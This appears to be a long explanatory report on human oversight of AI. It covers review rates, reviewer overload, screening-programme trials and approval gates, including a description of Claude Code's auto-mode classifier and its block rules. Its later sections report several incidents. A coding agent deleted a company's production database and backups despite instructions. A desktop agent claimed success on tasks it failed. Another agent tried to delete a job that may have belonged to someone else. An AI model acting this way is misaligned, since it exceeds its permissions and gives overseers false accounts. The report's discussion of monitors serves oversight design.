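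|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A good system can easily fail such a test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without an error. An organisation should therefore plan to test more cases than the minimum and decide in advance how many errors it will allow.

Small samples support only weak claims. Carter and Woolson give the example of a chemotherapy drug that damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%.

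The cases counted should also be a random sample of those the AI would settle alone, with the correct answer known for each. An error-free record on adult scans is no evidence of how well the AI reads infants' scans, and 299 similar steps in one agent's run are closer to one independent case than to 299.

For rare and serious errors, the number of test cases needed soon becomes impractical. In the earlier example of an agent that might delete the wrong records, the agent should act alone only if its chance of error is below 0.02%. Supporting the claim that it meets this limit takes about 15,000 error-free deletions.

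### Different rates for different risks

Few companies will have run 15,000 test deletions, but a company may have plenty of evidence that the same agent can search files safely. This difference supports proportional intervention, which sets the share of cases sent to a person according to the risk and uncertainty of the work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for irreversible, high-impact, novel or uncertain ones. IMDA, the Singapore regulator, similarly advises organisations to define checkpoints for human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit the oversight regularly.

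Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, Anthropic found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. (Claude did the classifying, and could not see what happened outside the recorded context.) A company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day with that share might set its rates like this:

| Risk tier | Actions a day | Share reviewed | Reviews a day |
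|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files, running tests | 9,000 | 0.5%, at random | 45 |
| Changes that are easy to undo | 920 | 5%, the least certain | 46 |
| Irreversible actions | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1.7% | 171 |

If reviewers instead checked a random 1.7% of all actions, they would do the same amount of work but see only one or two of the 80 irreversible ones. A hospital could also vary the rate by reviewing a small sample of routine bone-age readings and a much larger share of "no bleed" answers on head scans.

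People don't necessarily supervise agents this way. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Complexity is not the same as risk, and the drop is probably partly because approving every step becomes impractical in a long task. Experienced users of Claude Code also approve less and interrupt more. Newer users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 past sessions do so in more than 40%. The share of turns that users interrupt rises with experience from 5% to about 9%.

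### How often a coding agent interrupts its users

Cursor's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how the company varies its checks on its coding agent with the stakes. A small model reviews actions before the agent carries them out. Most actions skip this review because they are on a list of permitted commands or run in an isolated sandbox. The model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent then receives the reason for the block and can often find a safer way to continue without asking the user.

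About 7% of chats in this mode have at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak contrast this with some business customers who previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked, but the first figure is a share of chats and the second is a share of actions, so they can't be compared directly. If the model reviewed ten actions in a chat, had a 4% chance of blocking each one, and interrupted the user at every block, 34% of such chats would have an interruption. The 7% figure is therefore probably low in large part because the agent can change course by itself when blocked.

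These observed rates don't show that 7% is the right rate. Gomes and McPeak do not report how many dangerous actions the model allowed, which matters because a model that allowed everything would interrupt nobody. They tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from the company's own developers, plus invented cases of agents reading secrets or altering live data. Some cases got different verdicts on repeated runs, such as six approvals and four blocks, which usually meant the written policy was too vague.

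### When there are more flags than staff can review

A threshold that suits the reliability target may still produce more flags than people can review. Suppose agents take 20,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful, and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That makes about 200 false flags a day, which would take nearly 17 hours to review at five minutes each. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore treats the size of the review queue as part of the choice of threshold.

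If 120 flags arrive each day and staff can review 100, the backlog after ten days is 200 cases, or two full days of work. Reviewers can avoid a backlog by hurrying, but their accuracy may fall. Raising the threshold for flagging a case also clears the backlog, but it lowers reliability. In the 1,000-case example, a team that could review only 100 cases would reach 93.5% reliability instead of 95%.

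Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used 125 agent actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases, to simulate what happens when a reviewer is overloaded. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set capacity. Each further review then lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
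|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer was worse in each scenario, but Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumed decline in accuracy. No real reviewers took part, so the table's rates are not suitable for copying, but they do give a reason to measure how accuracy changes over a shift.

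A router can also adjust to the reviewer. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) builds a fatigue curve into the decision to hand over a case. In a chest X-ray test, the router in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* kept more cases for the AI as the reader tired and fewer when the reader was accurate. Both papers simulated the readers' fatigue in their tests. The approach makes sense when someone has to decide each case straight away, but the AI is no more accurate when the reader is tired. If a doubtful case can wait until morning, holding it for a fresh reader may be better than leaving it to the AI or a tired reader.

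*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises setting a maximum load for each reviewer and risk tier. If flags exceed that maximum, the company should slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers. Each option has drawbacks, but none lowers the standard of review without anyone noticing.

### A sudden rise, or no flags at all

Once the rate is set, a change in it can be a sign of drift. Gaube and colleagues list alert rates, clusters of overrides and software updates among the signals that a hospital should monitor, and stress that it needs to separate random variation from real drift. If a tool normally flags 20 of 100 scans a day, the count will typically vary by about four in either direction by chance alone.

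A cumulative-sum chart can detect a smaller rise that persists. It keeps a running total, as CURA does for agents. Here the total is of flags above a daily allowance. If the allowance is 24, for example, counts of 23, 27, 26, 28 and 27 give totals of 0, 3, 5, 9 and 12. No single day stands out, but an alarm set at 10 would go off on the fifth day.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes such charts for a related signal, how often clinicians disagree with an AI "judge" that checks another system's work. A rise may reflect a change in the judge, the clinical system or the patient population. The paper recommends a review in proportion to the risk. If the judge blocks unsafe outputs, the paper warns against switching it off before checking that the fallback works.

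Some changes turn out to matter little. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at the Israeli provider Clalit Health Services that predicts which patients are likely to need hospital care. In mid-2023, monitoring detected a shift in one of its 48 inputs, a blood test for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. The paper notes that the shift could have affected the predictions if the model had relied more heavily on that input. A sudden rise in flags is therefore a reason to look for the cause before deciding whether the AI's answers have become worse.

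When a tool flags no cases, it may be because none needed review, but the trigger may also be broken or, like REGLLM's missing-citation rule, test for the wrong thing. A zero is more suspicious when more flags were expected. If a tool normally flags 1% of cases, the chance of no flags in 100 cases is 37%, so a zero is unremarkable. In 300 cases the chance is about 5%, and somebody should check the trigger.

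The quickest way to check the trigger is to feed in cases that should set it off, such as a child's scan for a tool approved only for adults. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests planting known errors in the approval queue to test the reviewers. Planting them before cases reach the detector tests the trigger as well. A company should also have people check a random sample of the cases that the AI settled alone, because the intervention rate gives no information about errors in those cases.

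## What happened when screening programmes let AI settle some cases alone?

In a Spanish breast-screening trial, AI settled nearly two-thirds of the scans without a radiologist. This strategy found more cancers than the usual method but also led to more callbacks of healthy women. In three other large studies, in Germany, Scotland and Sweden, at least one radiologist read every scan.

Screening programmes in Europe usually use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If they disagree, a third reader or a group discussion decides whether to recall the woman for further tests such as ultrasound. This takes a lot of radiologists' time because few of the women have cancer. In the German study, about six in every 1,000 did, so finding those six took around 2,000 readings.

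AI can take over part of this work in several ways. It can clear low-risk scans without anyone reading them. It can decide only the cases where it is certain of "recall" or "normal" and leave the rest to two readers, which is a form of the deferral described earlier. It can prompt a second look at scans that radiologists have passed but it rates as suspicious. Or it can assign one reader to most scans and two to those with the highest risk.

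### AITIC: nobody reads the low-risk scans

Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested the first of these designs in Córdoba and reported the results in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). The trial, called AITIC, included 31,301 women. Just over half had ordinary digital mammograms, and the rest had tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin slices.

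A commercial AI system, Transpara 1.7, gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 7 counted as normal without a reader. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 8 to 10, with the AI's help. In parallel, two radiologists read every scan without AI. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the counts:

| | Double reading | AI strategy |
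|---|---|---|
| Scans that nobody read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose by 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). Recalls rose by 14.8%. The researchers had set a limit of a 5% relative increase beforehand, so the strategy failed on recalls. Calculated from the table, the increases were about 220 more women recalled and 30 more cancers found.

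Both increases came from the ordinary mammograms, where detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, detection and recalls stayed about the same while the workload fell by 65.5%. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* describes an earlier simulation on Córdoba tomosynthesis scans that had predicted 16.7% fewer recalls. The simulation used a somewhat different strategy and an older version of the AI. It also relied on readings radiologists had already made, so it couldn't show how they would react to the AI's marks.

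AITIC left some scans unread by radiologists and gave radiologists AI support on the rest. The extra cancers must have come from the scans read with AI support, because leaving a scan unread can't find a cancer. The unread scans contained 11 cancers that standard double reading found, or one known missed cancer for about every 3,600 readings saved. If radiologists had read every scan with AI support, they would probably have found most of those 11 as well, but the programme would not have saved the work.

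### What the paired design can show about missed cancers

Each woman's scan went through both strategies, so differences between two groups of women can't explain the results. The design also shows which cancers one strategy missed and the other found. Of the 252 cancers detected, both strategies found 174, the AI strategy alone found 54, and double reading alone found 24. Eleven of those 24 were on scans that the AI strategy left unread. Radiologists read the other 13 with AI support and did not recall the women.

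*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with the AI to 54 missed without it. The like-for-like figures are 24 and 54. The company also reports that most of the cancers on the unread scans had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers, so they were probably hard to see.

Nine of the 11 cancers that the AI wrongly cleared were on tomosynthesis scans, although fewer than half of the unread scans were of that type. That works out to about one cancer found by standard readers per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis scans, compared with about 0.2 per 1,000 unread mammograms. The AI may be weaker on tomosynthesis, or radiologists may see more on it. Either way, these nine cancers were in the group whose detection rate was called "stable".

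The design can't show how many cancers both strategies missed. These cancers may appear later as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screening rounds. But every woman had both kinds of reading, and no group was cleared by AI alone, so researchers can't attribute an interval cancer to either strategy.

Another dataset gives a rough idea of how many cancers AITIC's unread scans contained. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied the same version of Transpara to 117,709 past examinations for which interval cancers were known. About 80,000 of them scored 1 to 7, and these included 93 cancers. Radiologists had found 32 of these at screening, and the other 61 were interval cancers. At that rate, AITIC's unread scans would contain about 23 cancers, roughly twice the known 11. The interval cancers mean that 11 is too low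 an estimate for the unread scans. They don't count against the AI strategy in a comparison with double reading, because double reading missed them too and some may not have been visible at the time.

### The Dutch test: AI decides only when it is certain

In AITIC, a low score meant both "probably healthy" and "no reader needed". Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center separated these two judgments. They used 41,469 past examinations from the Dutch screening programme, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the press release for their study in *Radiology*.

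Their AI finds suspicious regions in the mammogram, estimates how likely each is to be malignant and combines the results into a score from 1 to 100 for the whole examination. It also calculates the uncertainty of its prediction. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* compares eight measures of uncertainty, some of which require repeated runs of the model. The best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region, which is 1 when that probability is 50% and 0.29 when it is 5% or 95%.

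Two radiologists read the scan if its uncertainty was above a threshold, whatever its cancer score. Otherwise, the cancer score alone determined whether the woman was recalled, based on a second threshold. The team chose both thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

AI settled 38.1% of the test examinations, reducing the number radiologists had to read by the same share. The strategy found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 for double reading. If the AI had read every examination alone, it would have had to recall 52.8 women per 1,000 to find about as many cancers. If scans had gone to radiologists only because they had a high cancer score, radiologists would have had to read 91.1% of the examinations to match the results of double reading.

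In two published examples, women with invasive cancer had cancer scores of 40 and 44, too low for the AI to recall them. Their uncertainties of 0.86 and 0.98 were above the threshold, so their scans would have gone to radiologists. A third woman, aged 52, had a score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, which counted as certain. Hers was the only cancer found at screening that the strategy would have missed in this way. One of her two original readers had also judged the scan normal.

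Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result, so more of their scans would still go to radiologists. But Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes where the AI was less certain. Sending these women's scans to a radiologist therefore doesn't guarantee them the same accuracy as everyone else.

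Of the women recalled, the AI would have recalled 19% without a radiologist. That is only about 4.5 women per 1,000 screened, so a radiologist could check all of these recalls and the programme would still keep almost all of the savings. Verboom suggests that this check may make the AI's recalls more acceptable, since most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

Like the Córdoba simulation, the study is limited because it replayed old readings. It also didn't measure reading time. If the uncertain scans take longer than average to read, a 38% drop in examinations would save less than 38% of the reading time.

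### Studies that kept a person on every scan

Germany's PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), compared 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read with AI with 201,079 whose scans both radiologists read without it. The software labelled more than half of all scans "normal", but radiologists still read them and made the decision. If a radiologist judged a scan normal that the software had rated among the most suspicious, an alert marked the region and prompted a second look.

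After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group. The AI group also had slightly fewer recalls. The alert appeared on 2,233 scans. Radiologists rejected it about half the time, and the alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The study was not randomised, and some radiologists looked at the AI's label before choosing which software to use, so the result depends on how well the adjustment corrected for that.

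Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans labelled "normal". Detection would still have been 16.7% rather than 17.6% higher than without AI, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. The loss looks small because radiologists in the AI group found only 20 cancers among these 154,891 scans, or 0.13 per 1,000.

But they typically spent just 16 seconds on each. In the group without AI support, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI had also rated normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. The difference could be due to chance or the choice of software, but it could also arise because the label made readers less careful. If so, the calculation understates how many cancers a programme would miss by leaving those scans unread.

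*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study in Aberdeen that combined a live test with simulations. Two radiologists read the scans of 10,889 women as usual, and the AI flagged 1,345 that they had cleared. Senior readers reviewed these, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, on top of the 106 found by routine reading. They dismissed more than half of the flags after checking the women's earlier mammograms, which the AI didn't use.

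The workload saving in GEMINI was simulated. In the simulation, one radiologist still read every scan, and the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a scan was normal. This would have cut the number of readings by up to 31%, even after adding the reviews of flagged scans, or by 19% with three people at each review instead of one.

MASAI, in Sweden, is the strongest of these studies on missed cancers, because it randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to screening with or without AI and then followed them for two years. AI sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious findings for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% lower reading workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the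 full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for "not worse", which allowed an increase of up to 20%, but it does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presents the 12% difference as a reduction.

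The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. Screening with AI found 338 cancers, 76 more than screening without it, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared within two years. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, so finding them earlier is useful. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping the woman.

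MASAI's results support using one reader instead of two on lower-risk scans, but they can't show whether a programme can remove the remaining reader, as AITIC did.

### A low cancer score is no test of familiarity

A Transpara score of 2 means that the AI found little that looked like cancer, not that the scan resembles those on which the AI performs well. In a later version, described in *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, the software searches the four standard views for specks of calcium and soft-tissue lesions, rates each suspicious region from 1 to 100, and converts the highest rating into the overall score. None of these steps compares the scan with the training data. If the AI overlooks an unusual tumour, or a new scanner setting blurs the calcium specks, the scan can get the same low score as a scan of a healthy breast.

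The past examinations with known interval cancers contain a hint of this. With version 1.7, cancers were more common at the lowest score, 1 (14 among 14,347 examinations), than at a score of 2 (one among 5,930). The numbers are small, but one possible reason is that a score of 1 includes both clear breasts and breasts in which the AI missed the tumour. With version 2.1, only two cancers had a score of 1, while 15 had a score of 2.

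The Dutch uncertainty measure has a similar gap. It covers uncertainty about the regions the AI has found, but not the chance that the AI missed one. Like other confidence scores, it can also indicate high confidence on an unfamiliar image.

Such failures are hard to notice when AI clears scans alone. Staff noticed the mammography upgrade that tripled an AI tool's recall rate because they suddenly had too many flagged scans. A change that lowered the AI's scores would leave them with fewer scans to read and fewer women to recall, which they could mistake for an improvement. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes the AITIC researchers, who consider automated image-quality control and continuous surveillance necessary before a programme adopts their strategy.

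Random checks of cleared scans can't replace these. At the rate estimated above for AITIC, 1,000 cleared scans would contain about one cancer, and a radiologist might well miss it. A programme would notice a change sooner by tracking the share of each machine's scans that get a low score.

### Which scans stayed outside the studies

The limits of each system's competence depend on the women, images and machines in its study. The rules for excluding scans are often easier to find in a registry or methods section than in the headline results.

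| Study | Women and images | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| AITIC | Aged 50–71; no breast implants and no signs or symptoms of cancer | One maker |
| Dutch study | Women screened at one unit in Utrecht, 2003–2018 | One maker |
| PRAIM | Aged 50–69; no group of women excluded | Five makers |
| GEMINI | Exactly one image of each of the four standard views | One model, with no changes allowed during the study |
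| MASAI | Women at four Swedish sites; moderately to highly experienced radiologists | One type |

AITIC's exclusions include women with breast implants, according to its registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*. The trial therefore provides no evidence for clearing these women's scans, however low the score. ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm study, also excluded them because nobody had validated the AI for them (Dembrower, 2023).

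In GEMINI, the AI did not read 1,260 examinations, or 10.4% of those that reached it, because they didn't meet its requirements. For example, a woman who needed an extra image of one breast would fall outside the four-view rule. These women still had the usual double reading, so the requirements worked as an escalation trigger. Excluding them from AI reading also reduces the benefit for the programme as a whole. If the AI finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women whose scans it can read, and none among the others, the gain across both groups is about 0.9 per 1,000.

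Another 4,992 women's images never reached the AI because an old coding error ended sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity. This did not harm the women, because radiologists were reading every scan. In a programme where they weren't, the software would have to distinguish a missing AI result from a normal one.

Few studies report technical errors. Of the seven studies reviewed in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, which covered 447,676 examinations, only one did. PRAIM comes closest to ordinary use, because it included machines from five makers and three updates to the AI models during the study. But its radiologists still read the scans that the AI labelled "normal", so it is not direct evidence for leaving such scans unread.

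### Eye screening and photographs that the AI can't grade

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, has gone further in letting AI work alone. A nurse or assistant photographs the back of the eye, and the software decides whether the patient needs a specialist. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, has been available in the United States since 2018. Its possible results are "refer", "screen again in a year", and that the photographs are not good enough. In the last case, staff can retake them, and if that fails, the patient goes to an eye specialist.

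Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, and the system could give a result for 96.1% of patients. Its approval initially covered only one camera model and excluded pregnant women, in whom the disease can progress quickly. A low disease score can't replace these limits or the image check, because a badly blurred photograph also shows no disease.

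The check can also send far too many people to a specialist. When Google introduced its eye-screening AI in 11 Thai clinics in 2018 and 2019, the system rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images, or 21%. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that many clinics had no properly darkened room, which made the photographs worse, and that nurses could sometimes read images that the software rejected. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which could mean a long journey and lost pay, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

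Those figures describe an early rollout, not the current technology. US regulators have since cleared other autonomous systems, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS, and clinics use them in everyday care. Breast screening is at an earlier stage. When the AITIC results appeared in March 2026, ScreenPoint Medical noted that Transpara's approved uses in the United States and Europe still did not include reading mammograms without a radiologist.

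## Which decisions should wait for approval however confident the AI is?

An organisation should require approval for an action when nobody could undo a mistake and nobody has shown that the AI's mistakes are rare enough. It should also require approval for any action the AI doesn't have permission to take. Deleting a company's customer records needs mandatory approval, but editing a file in a project that keeps every earlier version usually doesn't.

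### The argument for a mandatory gate

An AI can be confident and wrong, as the liver-tumour model was when it outlined part of a spleen and the desktop agent was when it claimed success on most of the tasks it failed. A rule that required approval only when confidence was low would let such mistakes through.

Some harm is also permanent. If an agent breaks a report, a colleague who notices days later can restore the old version, but if it deletes records that have no backup, any useful check must happen beforehand. In the earlier example, it would take about 15,000 error-free test deletions to show that an agent could safely delete records without approval. An agent's statement that it is 99.99% sure can't replace those tests. Requiring approval is therefore justified until someone has shown that the agent is right often enough, even if it is nearly always right.

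Finally, somebody must answer for the result. A patient can ask a radiologist to explain a missed tumour, and a regulator can take away the radiologist's licence, but neither of these works on a model. This is a weaker reason to require approval than it seems, because a person can be accountable without approving each case. A lift's manufacturer and the building's owner answer for its safety though nobody approves each journey, and a hospital can likewise name a person who answers for everything an AI tool does. Approving each case adds to accountability mainly when the decision belongs to a particular person, such as the owner of data that an agent would delete. That person also needs the time and information to decide, because a radiologist who signs 200 AI drafts an hour takes the blame but has little control over the results.

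An AI can be confident but wrong, and some mistakes cause permanent harm. These risks justify requiring human approval until the evidence is good enough to drop the requirement. Accountability can justify requiring approval permanently, but only for decisions that a particular person is responsible for.

The argument for requiring approval also depends on the reviewer catching some of the mistakes, because a reviewer who approves everything only delays the work.

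### Slow work and tired reviewers

The main objection to gates is that they slow work down and cause approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. But a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, which removes the gate's protection.

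The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. Part of this gap must exist because a plan contains more to disagree with, but the gap still suggests that people engage when the question is worth their time.

So the objection is a good reason not to require approval for every action, but it is weak against requiring approval for a few serious ones. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would ask for approval for four of them.

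Waiting for approval can also do permanent harm. If an AI tool suspects a bleed in a head scan, the diagnosis can wait for the radiologist, but the tool should move the scan up the radiologist's list at once, because a false alarm wastes a few minutes and a delay could be fatal.

### Four tests for an action

Four questions help to decide whether an action needs a gate:

- Can somebody restore the earlier state completely, and soon enough to prevent harm?
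- How many records, people or other systems does the action reach?
- Who bears the consequences if it goes wrong?
- Did the user authorise this action on this target, or only ask for something that the action might help with?

An incident logged internally at Anthropic shows why the question about authorisation needs such precise wording. A user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been somebody else's.

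The fact that an action is small or reversible shouldn't make up for poor authorisation. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI checkers that approve or block coding agents' actions. In one test, the checker in OpenAI's Codex rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, then approved 16 of them. In 15 of those 16 cases, the reasons it gave mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible.

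The table applies the questions to four common actions.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach and people affected | Authorisation | Gate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file in a project with version control | Yes, in seconds | One project, until its next release | Usually part of the request | No |
| Running a migration on a production database | Some steps only | Every program and customer that uses the database | Only if the user named this migration and this database | Yes |
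| Deleting data | Only from a separate backup that works | From one record to a whole company | Only if the user named the data | Yes, except for temporary files the agent made itself |
| Issuing a diagnostic report | Partly; treatment may already have begun | One patient, or many if the error repeats | Depends on the hospital's rules and the tool's approved use | Yes, unless trials support that exact use without a reader |

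Engineers can often reduce how much of a change needs careful review. Suppose an agent has to replace a column of full names with separate columns for first names and surnames. It can add the new columns, copy the names and switch each program over, and a person can reverse all of these steps. Only dropping the old column destroys data. The migration still needs approval at the start, because a slow one can lock a table that customers are using, but dropping the column needs a separate approval. For deletions, the database can hide the records for 30 days before erasing them, and engineers can require approval for the erasure.

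A diagnostic report is harder to split. A radiologist can correct a false "cancer" report, although the patient may have had a biopsy by then. A false "normal" report may go uncorrected for years because nobody has a reason to look at the scan again. The exception in the table covers tools such as the autonomous eye-screening systems, which their makers tested without a person reading the images. For these tools, a person approves the use in advance, based on a trial, instead of approving each result.

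### How an agent deleted a company's database

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It then used an access token with broad permissions to send Railway, the company's cloud provider, a single command that deleted the live database and its volume-level backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. The details come mostly from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The loss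 may not have been permanent, since ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data.

Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless somebody asked for them. The agent could act against those instructions, whereas a gate would have made the deletion impossible without approval. For example, the token could have lacked permission to delete, or Railway could have held the command until the account's owner confirmed it.

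The incident also shows how easily a company can get the reversibility test wrong. Backups offer little protection against a command that can also delete them, but having them might have made a deletion at PocketOS seem easy to undo.

### Building a gate step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to "remove the old test customers" from a company's database. A gate could handle the request like this:

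1. Hold the action. The agent's own credential only lets it read the database. To delete anything, it has to submit the command to the gate, which holds the other credential.
2. Show the exact change and the evidence. The reviewer sees the user's words, the command, the name of the database and a count that the gate has made itself. The command would delete 1,214 customers, 37 of whom placed an order last month. The screen also gives the date when somebody last restored the backup successfully.
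3. Record a named decision. The reviewer rejects the command because the 37 look like real customers. The log stores the reviewer's name, the time, the reason and what was on the screen.
4. Refuse if time runs out. If nobody answers within four hours, the gate rejects the command. If silence counted as consent, the gate would become what Baum and Laux call a switch.
5. Ask again if the action changes. The agent rewrites the command to leave out the 37, which makes it a new request. The reviewer approves the deletion of 1,177 customers. If the same command would delete 3,900 by the time it runs, the gate stops it and asks again.

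An approver needs to see more than the command, because an instruction to cancel job 48213 doesn't show whose job it is. Yang and colleagues gave AI checkers clear rules about which jobs an agent could cancel. The checkers missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations when they saw only the agent's commands, but 4% when they also saw the results of its earlier queries. These checkers were language models, but a person couldn't tell whose job it was from the number alone either.

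The gate should collect this evidence itself, because an agent's explanation can make a bad action sound reasonable. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automatic checker for this reason. It also hides the output of the agent's tools, and the checker did worse on unauthorised actions when it could read both the explanations and the output. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that showing a checker the tool output without the explanations can help, at least when the rules are clear.

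A reviewer could also judge a command by its actual result instead of a predicted one. The set-up in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) rolls back a blocked command and tells the agent why it was blocked. A company could use a similar method to try out a change and show the reviewer what happened. This works for files and databases, but not for a payment or an email to a customer.

The steps for a diagnostic report are much the same. The software holds the draft, and the radiologist sees it with the images, the earlier scans and any warning that the scan is unfamiliar. The signature applies to one version of the draft, so the radiologist has to sign again if new images or a software update alter it. The time limit needs a different design because a patient may be less able to wait than a deletion usually is. When time runs out, the report stays unissued and the scan goes to another radiologist.

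### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's auto mode is a middle course between asking the user about every action and asking about none. A separate AI model, the classifier, takes over most of the approvals. The company introduced it in March 2026 and in August made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It sorts actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | Check |
|---|---|---|
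| 1 | Reading and searching files, and actions that the user's own narrow rules allow | None |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project | None, because people can review the edits through version control |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, outside tools and files elsewhere on the computer | The classifier |

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it considers the same information again and reasons about it before deciding. It compares the action with more than twenty default block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. The rules cover four kinds of action:

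- causing permanent loss or sending internal data outside, for example by mass-deleting cloud storage
- weakening security, for example by switching off logging or changing the agent's own permissions
- trusting things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unknown source
- skipping review or affecting other people, for example by releasing software to production or changing a shared job that the agent didn't create

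These rules overlap heavily with the tests of reversibility, reach and who is affected. Under the classifier's instructions, anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

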